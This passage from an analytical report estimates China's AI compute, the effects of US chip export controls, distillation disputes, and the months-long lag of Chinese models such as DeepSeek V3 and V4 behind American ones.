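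The claim that V3 had cost less than $6 million attracted the most attention. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.576 million. The technical report states plainly that this covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. Many readers nonetheless took it for the cost of developing the model.

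DeepSeek's total number of chips is disputed. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that it had around 50,000 of the same Nvidia generation, including many weaker H20s. If that was right, the final training run of V3 used about 4 percent of them. Outsiders can't confirm the estimate, but a company that does a lot of research certainly needs more chips than a single training run uses.

The figure for the training run itself is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and amount of training text and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 also departed less from the trend than it seemed to. *LLMs4All* compares its cost with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, 9 to 18 times as much. But GPT-4 was 21 months older, and if algorithms improved threefold a year, that alone would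 have reduced the cost about sevenfold in that time.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a closer comparison, between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, a similar or slightly weaker model. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama, 11 times as many hours as V3 took. V3 took fewer mainly because it is a "mixture of experts," a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion, or 11 times as many. DeepSeek didn't invent this approach, and Llama was widely considered inefficient for its size, so the comparison makes V3 look somewhat more impressive than it was.

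Scarcity did shape some of DeepSeek's work. Its engineers got around the H800's slow links by writing software that let the chips compute while they exchanged data. They also did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits instead of 16. Jin and colleagues find that, around major US policy events, Chinese developers increased their copying of open language-model projects on GitHub much more than American developers did. But DeepSeek published its methods, so they also make American chips more productive. Scarcity can therefore improve everyone's algorithms without changing the compute ratio.

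DeepSeek's later models suggest that it still needs more chips. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^24. DeepSeek's pretraining compute therefore tripled in about a year and a half, while the frontier trend of fivefold growth a year would have produced an elevenfold increase. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, where DeepSeek's compute may have grown more.

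V4 is nevertheless much more efficient than its predecessor, V3.2. When processing a million tokens of text, it needs 27 percent as much computation and 10 percent as much working memory per token. DeepSeek puts V4's reasoning about three to six months behind the best American models.

The origin of V4's chips is contested. Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips banned from sale to China. If the reports are right, V4 is evidence of poor enforcement as well as good engineering. V3 is not evidence of poor enforcement, because it was trained on H800s, which were legal to export until October 2023.

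DeepSeek is now moving to Huawei's chips. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chips could run finished models well but still struggled with training. By December, DeepSeek was serving V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

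Training is the harder test for domestic chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more of them was a priority, and he expected Huawei to begin deliveries as early as the fourth quarter of 2026 (The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*). The company reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

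Huawei could probably supply enough chips to train V5. Suppose V5 takes 3 × 10^25 operations, three times as many as V4, and the chips run at 30 percent of their peak speed. A three-month run would then need about 13,000 chips, or 5 percent of the low forecast for a year's output. The memory shortage limits China's total compute much more than it limits one favored developer. The greater risk to V5 is that software faults and broken chips keep interrupting the run.

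### What distillation can copy

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects its answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The new model learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute. That ratio probably doesn't carry over to today's frontier models.

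Distillation is an ordinary technique that companies also use on their own models. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese developers had made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 per account, which could look like ordinary heavy use. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy later published a memo on the problem, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to address it.

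Skeptics reply that the accusers overstate how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. A student model also needs a capable base before it can learn advanced skills from a teacher model, and pretraining that base took 96 percent of the chip-hours for V3. Anthropic itself says that distillation works well only above some minimum amount of compute.

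But volume isn't a good measure of value. A few billion well-chosen tokens can make a large difference in the final stage of training, and they can save a follower the expense of writing difficult problems and checking solutions. In V3's final stage, DeepSeek distilled reasoning from one of its own R1 models, using only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours.

Distillation has other limits. A customer usually sees only the words a closed model produces, while a company distilling its own model can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which is far more informative. A model's answers also reveal little about how to build the next one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that distillation reproduces the best existing capabilities cheaply but does less to extend them. A follower that relies on distillation will struggle to take the lead.

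The difference between ordinary and catch-up progress gives a rough upper bound on the effect of distillation. With a compute ratio of 11, the lead is about 11 months at the ordinary rate of progress and five to seven months at the catch-up rate. If distillation accounted for the entire difference, stopping it would add four to six months to the lead, several times as much as ending smuggling would. The true gain is probably much smaller, because distillation is only one of several reasons why the catch-up rate is higher.

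The main accusers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which lose customers to cheaper Chinese models. Almost nobody else can see the account records, so outsiders can't easily check their claims. Anthropic also cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves Chinese developers from building their own data pipelines. Distillation is probably common, but nobody has shown how many months it saves.

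### Papers, employees and weights

Published research has probably helped Chinese developers more than distillation has. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations Barnett cataloged for DeepSeek-V3, and even that may be an overcount, since developers tend to cite their own work. The Transformer and the 2022 rule on model size, which account for most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, were both published openly. Even if American companies now keep such discoveries secret, Chinese developers can still use the ones already published.

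Employees who change jobs carry knowledge that papers leave out, especially about what didn't work. If nine out of ten promising ideas fail, someone who knows which nine can save a new employer 90 percent of the experiments. This knowledge is most useful to a company short of chips. Chip controls don't prevent employees from taking it to a new employer, and hiring restrictions would also drive away foreign researchers whom American companies need.

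Unlike a customer, a thief who takes a model's weights can run the model without limits, remove its safeguards, and train another model on its full output probabilities. But the weights don't include the training data or the training methods, and the stolen model goes out of date. To keep up with the leader, a follower would have to keep stealing or learn to build the next model itself. Theft would therefore help most just before a lead matters, for example if the stolen model could already do most AI research.

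Open-weight releases make stealing models unnecessary. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), American companies such as Meta pioneered these releases, but Chinese companies now lead. An American ban on them would therefore hold China back less than it once would have. In May, Anthropic thought that Chinese developers were starting to keep their best models closed, but in July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

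British and American government testers found that K3 was the best open model at hacking but well behind the closed ones. On a test of 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models succeeded on about 20. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see the full gap. The results suggest that Chinese models can be further behind on hard tasks than DeepSeek's estimate for V4 implies, though K3 comes from another company and hacking is only one skill.

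### Restricting the models themselves

Since a follower can copy a model without importing any chips, the US government has begun to control models too. The 2025 rule on model weights, which BIS never enforced, would have let foreigners keep using American models over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further, requiring Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States.

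Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The Commerce Department then removed the requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to June 12 and the models' return to July 1.

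The order was too brief to have much effect on the lead, but it showed that a license requirement would be hard to enforce. The people behind the 24,000 accounts had already lied about who they were, so the requirement would stop them only if Anthropic checked identities much more strictly. Stricter checks would take time to set up and would burden honest customers. A narrower rule against Chinese companies and their fronts would do less damage to the bloc but would depend on the same checks.

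American companies could also keep their best models internal. Chinese developers could then no longer distill them or use them for their own research, as Anthropic says they do now. If this lengthened the delay in copying American methods from six months to a year, it would add a bit over two months to the lead when G is 15. If AI research made algorithms improve five times as fast, the longer delay would add four to five months. Both figures assume that nobody steals the models.

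However, a company that doesn't sell its model loses revenue that would pay for chips, and security defenders lose access to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Releasing a model only to such partners is a reasonable compromise, since a few dozen known organizations are much easier to monitor than millions of customers.

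Even so, one company acting alone can't keep a capability out of China. If Anthropic held back a model and OpenAI released an equally good one a month later, Chinese developers could distill OpenAI's. Anthropic would have delayed them by a month and lost the sales. Keeping models internal would lengthen the bloc's lead substantially only if all the leading American companies did it, and each would have a strong commercial reason to be the first to stop.

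## Adding up the compute and checking it against the models

Chinese developers can import, smuggle, rent or make chips, and they can copy methods and models. Adding up the chips gives a compute ratio, which the lead formula converts into an expected lead in months. The actual gap between Chinese and American models is a rough check on that estimate.

### How much compute China has

In April 2026, ChinaTalk put China's compute at about 2.8 million H100e, roughly as of the end of 2025:

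| Source of compute | Middle estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends match the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so it would be right only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

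Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by then, so China could use about 14 percent of the total and the rest of the world had six times as much. The next table counts the rest of the world as the bloc, including neutral countries such as the Gulf states, so it somewhat overstates the bloc's compute.

| What counts as China's compute | China's total | Compute ratio | Lead if G = 15 | Lead if G = 5 |
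|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's count | 2.84 million | 6.0 | 8 months | 13 months |
| With Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling (660,000) | 3.05 million | 5.6 | 8 months | 13 months |
| With Epoch AI's high estimate of smuggling (1.6 million) | 3.99 million | 4.0 | 6 months | 10 months |
| Without rented chips | 1.82 million | 10 | 10 months | 17 months |
| Legal imports and Chinese chips only | 1.36 million | 14 | 12 months | 19 months |

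Using Epoch AI's smuggling figure instead of ChinaTalk's shortens the lead by less than two weeks, and leaving out rented chips lengthens it by about two months when G is 15.

Trade statistics provide some separate evidence on smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Unlike the larger estimates, this one doesn't require guessing how much smuggling goes undetected, but it covers only one route, and customs agencies sometimes record the same goods differently.

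The evidence on renting is worse. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely. The high end would mean Chinese companies use more than half of the world's AI compute, which is hard to believe when they are paying triple last year's price for servers.

### Other ways of counting

Published figures for China's share of the world's compute range from 5 to 21 percent, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure, just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, which is less than any one of the top American cloud companies owned. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese chips from companies other than Huawei. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips come to about 6 percent of the world total, close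 to Epoch AI's figure. But ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Epoch AI's October 2026 study put China's share of the compute sold since 2022 at about 10 percent. The study used customs records because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, according to 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary. China's share by number of chips was higher, at 18 percent, because its chips are slower on average. ChinaTalk's total for China, excluding rented chips, is 9 percent of the world's compute, close to Epoch's figure.

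An official Chinese speech, which a reader of ChinaTalk's count pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). That is about 1.6 million H100e if officials count 16-bit operations, again close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million excluding rentals, but only half as much if they count 8-bit operations.

*China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan. He puts China's current share at 21 percent and the United States' at 46 percent. That ratio of about two would give the United States a lead of only three or four months when G is 15. But Wu's figures cover computing capacity in general, which probably includes ordinary servers, so they are a poor guide to AI chips.

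ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, by Nick Corvino, starts from what Chinese AI companies do with their chips:

- Running models for customers keeps about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. If the chips that serve customers are busy 55 percent of the time, China needs 431,000 of them.
- Training and experiments need a pool of about 128,000 more, which raises the total to roughly 558,000.
- Many other chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Corvino assumes that only 20 percent of the whole stock is in use, and 558,000 divided by 0.2 is 2.8 million.

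The total depends heavily on the percentage used in the last step, ranging from 5.6 million chips at 10 percent to 1.9 million at 30 percent. The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for customers or for the next training run. Applying the 20 percent only to the chips working at a given moment (237,000 for customers and an average of about 34,000 for training) gives about 1.4 million. The match with ChinaTalk's chip count is therefore weaker support than it looks.

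### What happened in 2026

One forecast for 2026 expected China to acquire the equivalent of 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60 percent of that compute would come from legally imported H200s and 25 percent from Huawei chips. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad through front companies. If a B300, like a B200, counts as 2.5 H100e, the total is about 800,000 H100e, including 480,000 H200s.

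The forecast seems to have been roughly right about how many H200s the US would allow Nvidia to export, but wrong about how many China would accept. About 600,000 were reportedly stuck in Hong Kong in November. Far fewer had reached the mainland, some of them through intermediaries, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia didn't expect the trade either, since its August outlook for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data center chips in China, but it then sold $2.4 billion worth.

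The forecast did better on Huawei. It implied about 200,000 H100e of Huawei chips, and the company's expected revenue suggests between 160,000 and 320,000. Nobody has published a good estimate of smuggling in 2026.

A rough update for the end of 2026 might add 100,000 H200s, 300,000 H100e of Chinese chips, 480,000 smuggled H100e (as many as in 2025) and 500,000 rented H100e. China would then have about 4.2 million H100e. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the world total would be around 50 million H100e. The ratio would rise from 6 to about 11, and the lead from 8 months to between 10 and 11 months when G is 15. If rented compute doubled instead of growing by half, the ratio would be between 9 and 10.

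*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also uses a ratio of 9 to 1. Parrack argues that this American advantage matters more than a research lead of a few months, because AI systems will increasingly do the work of researchers, employees and soldiers.

Chinese chipmakers are growing, but too slowly to keep their share. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise 60 percent in 2026, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. World sales of compute probably grew by about 150 percent that year. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia.

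The largest data centers differ by nearly as much. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that the AI computers at Horinger can draw up to 286 megawatts. They expect the site to stay far behind Colossus 2 in Tennessee until at least 2028.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model's score on its Capabilities Index and finding when an American model first reached that score. If a Chinese model released in October matches an American one from March, the lag is seven months, which is about the average Epoch AI has found since 2023.

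Some measures make the gap look much smaller. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on Stanford University's annual AI Index. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the index found that the best American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the American one was 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026.

A lead of 2.7 percent and a lag of seven months can both be true. If the best score on a test rises by 5 percent a year, a gap of 2.7 percent equals a lag of more than six months, but if it rises by 20 percent a year, the same gap equals a lag of less than two. Only the lag in months can be compared with the formula.

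Harder tests tend to show larger gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. It found the widest gap in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. The 2026 government tests of Kimi K3 showed a similarly wide gap in hacking.

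Most recent estimates put the lag of Chinese models at six to nine months. The AI Futures Project estimated seven months in August, and Amodei's upper range in November was 6 to 12 months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. DeepSeek gave a lower estimate of three to six months for V4, but it was assessing its own model. The gap may have started to widen in the autumn, but a difference of two months is within the error of these estimates.

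### Why test scores can understate the gap

Developers can train on questions similar to those in the benchmarks that journalists and customers look at, which raises a model's score faster than its usefulness. American developers do this too, but a follower has more to gain from looking nearly as good as the leader. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, has a similar effect. The model learns most about the kinds of questions its developer asked, so it may do well on familiar problems and badly on long or unusual tasks.

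Part of the gap is also between models that haven't been released. Suppose an American company tests a model for four months before release, and a Chinese company releases its own after one month. If the released models are seven months apart, the companies' best internal models are ten months apart. A comparison of publicly available models would also have left out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use.

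Epoch AI's method also measures how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now, so it understates the time China needs to catch up if American developers are moving faster than Chinese ones. If they were moving 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration, a measured lag of seven months would mean that China needs about 13 months to reach today's American level.

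### Comparing the lag with the formula

For the end of 2025, the national compute ratio of 6 implies a lead of 8 months when G is 15, which is close to the observed 7 months. But this test is easy to pass. With G anywhere from 5 to 50, the same ratio implies a lead of between 5 and 13 months, so most plausible observations would have fitted.

The formula no longer matches the observed lead when it is applied to individual developers. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it used half for training and research, and a leading Chinese developer had a fifth of Corvino's national training pool of 128,000 H100e, the ratio would be 33. The formula would then predict a lead of more than 15 months, twice what Epoch AI observes. These inputs are rough, and Corvino may have underestimated the pool, since he based it on DeepSeek's reported training run. But if they are even approximately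 right, Chinese developers are doing much better than the formula would predict from their chips alone.

Copying is the most likely reason. If published methods and distillation raise G to 50, a ratio of 33 gives a lag of 11 months instead of 15. Chinese developers may also put more of their compute into a few training runs and less into failed experiments, because American companies and academics have already published many of the results. American companies, by contrast, have to spend a lot of compute exploring ideas nobody has tried.

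Talent could explain some of the rest. Rogelberg reports that very few technical experts still move to the United States. More good researchers are presumably staying in China, which would help Chinese developers regardless of the controls. This effect would be gradual, so it can't explain much of the change in any one year.

Chinese developers may also have different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have led them to compete on other kinds of progress. A company that puts its best people on cheap models for factories will lag further on an advanced mathematics test than if it were trying to win. Some of the lag would then reflect a choice, though a chip shortage may be one reason for that choice.

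### What Chinese developers report

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has called the chip bans the real difficulty, and other Chinese AI leaders have made similar complaints. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to next-generation research. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a ten-day tour of Chinese AI companies including Moonshot, concludes that compute shortages were holding them back. The article cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. This holds if rented chips are excluded, since ChinaTalk's total for China is then 1.8 million H100e.

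These people have mixed motives. A chip shortage is a convenient excuse for being behind, and complaining about it might persuade Beijing to let in more H200s. On the other hand, Corvino thinks Chinese developers have good reason to understate how much compute they use, because doing so makes them look efficient and attracts less attention from Washington.

Jensen Huang disagrees with them, arguing in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* that China already has enough compute for frontier AI and could make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many. Huang was trying to sell chips to China. His argument works only if China has that many chips, and it doesn't, because memory limits Huawei's output.

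Chinese companies' actions are better evidence than their statements or Huang's, and both their huge RTX orders and the tripled price of H200 servers point to a shortage. Corvino also calculated that if Chinese use of AI grew fivefold in 2026, the rate at which worldwide use had been growing, China would need about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. It probably has less than half of that. Better algorithms and keeping chips busier can fill some of the gap, but one would still expect a shortage.

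### How much of the gap comes from the controls

American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones, so a chip shortage doesn't show that the controls caused the whole compute gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* cites both the controls and a lack of capital as causes. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. They average about $160 billion each, roughly nine times Alibaba's annual rate, so the difference in spending is about as large as the difference in compute.

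The controls do have some effect. Companies budget for what they can buy, so Chinese companies would probably have spent much more with free access to the best chips. The RTX orders, at $35 billion, were worth about two years of Alibaba's planned spending. However, three companies placed those orders, and they may have asked for more than they needed because they expected to receive only a fraction.

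European companies can buy Nvidia's best chips freely, yet Europe 2031 estimates that Europe's share of world AI compute has fallen to about 5 percent, from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. The American spending boom has therefore reduced the share of a region that faces no controls, and would presumably have reduced China's even without controls. But Europe has no leading developers on the scale of Alibaba or ByteDance, so China might have kept more of its share.

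Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue. If it had kept the same share of the world's compute, the ratio at the end of 2026 would be 3 to 4 instead of about 11, and the lead would be five to six months instead of ten or eleven. By this rough estimate, the controls account for about five months of the lead. That figure is more likely too high than too low, given what happened to Europe, and some of the difference comes from Beijing's own import block. The earlier calculation, which counted only the higher price that Chinese companies pay for compute, gave two months and was probably too low.

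IFP's estimates for 2026 suggest the effect could be larger. They put the American advantage in newly produced compute at 21 to 49 times without chip exports or smuggling, but at only 1.2 to 6.7 times with unrestricted H200 sales. If those ratios applied to the whole stock of chips, the difference would amount to roughly 9 to 13 months when G is 15. But they apply only to one year's production, and the upper end assumes very high Chinese demand. Beijing has also refused to admit most of the H200s, so American permission isn't enough to produce such sales.

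Over two-thirds of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e consists of foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled or rented, and TSMC made many of the dies for Huawei's chips. The models of 2025 and early 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what tighter controls could do. If the supply of TSMC dies has run out and the new rule reduces renting, the effect on models should appear no earlier than 2027, because companies need time to run short of chips and to finish training.

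Chip prices would help to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of American spending. Heavy spending by American companies makes chips more expensive everywhere, while controls raise the price in China relative to the price in places like Singapore. A persistent difference, after subtracting tariffs and dealers' ordinary margins, would show that Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. It would not measure how many months of lead that shortage creates, and Beijing's import block also raises the Chinese price.

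The new rule on rented computing could provide a better test once it applies to existing data centers in February 2027. Some Chinese developers depend heavily on rented chips, while others hardly use them. If the heavy users' models fall further behind over the following year and the others' keep pace, the controls are the likely cause. If both groups fall behind equally, American spending or faster American research is a better explanation. Researchers would need to know how much computing each developer rents, and cloud companies don't publish that.
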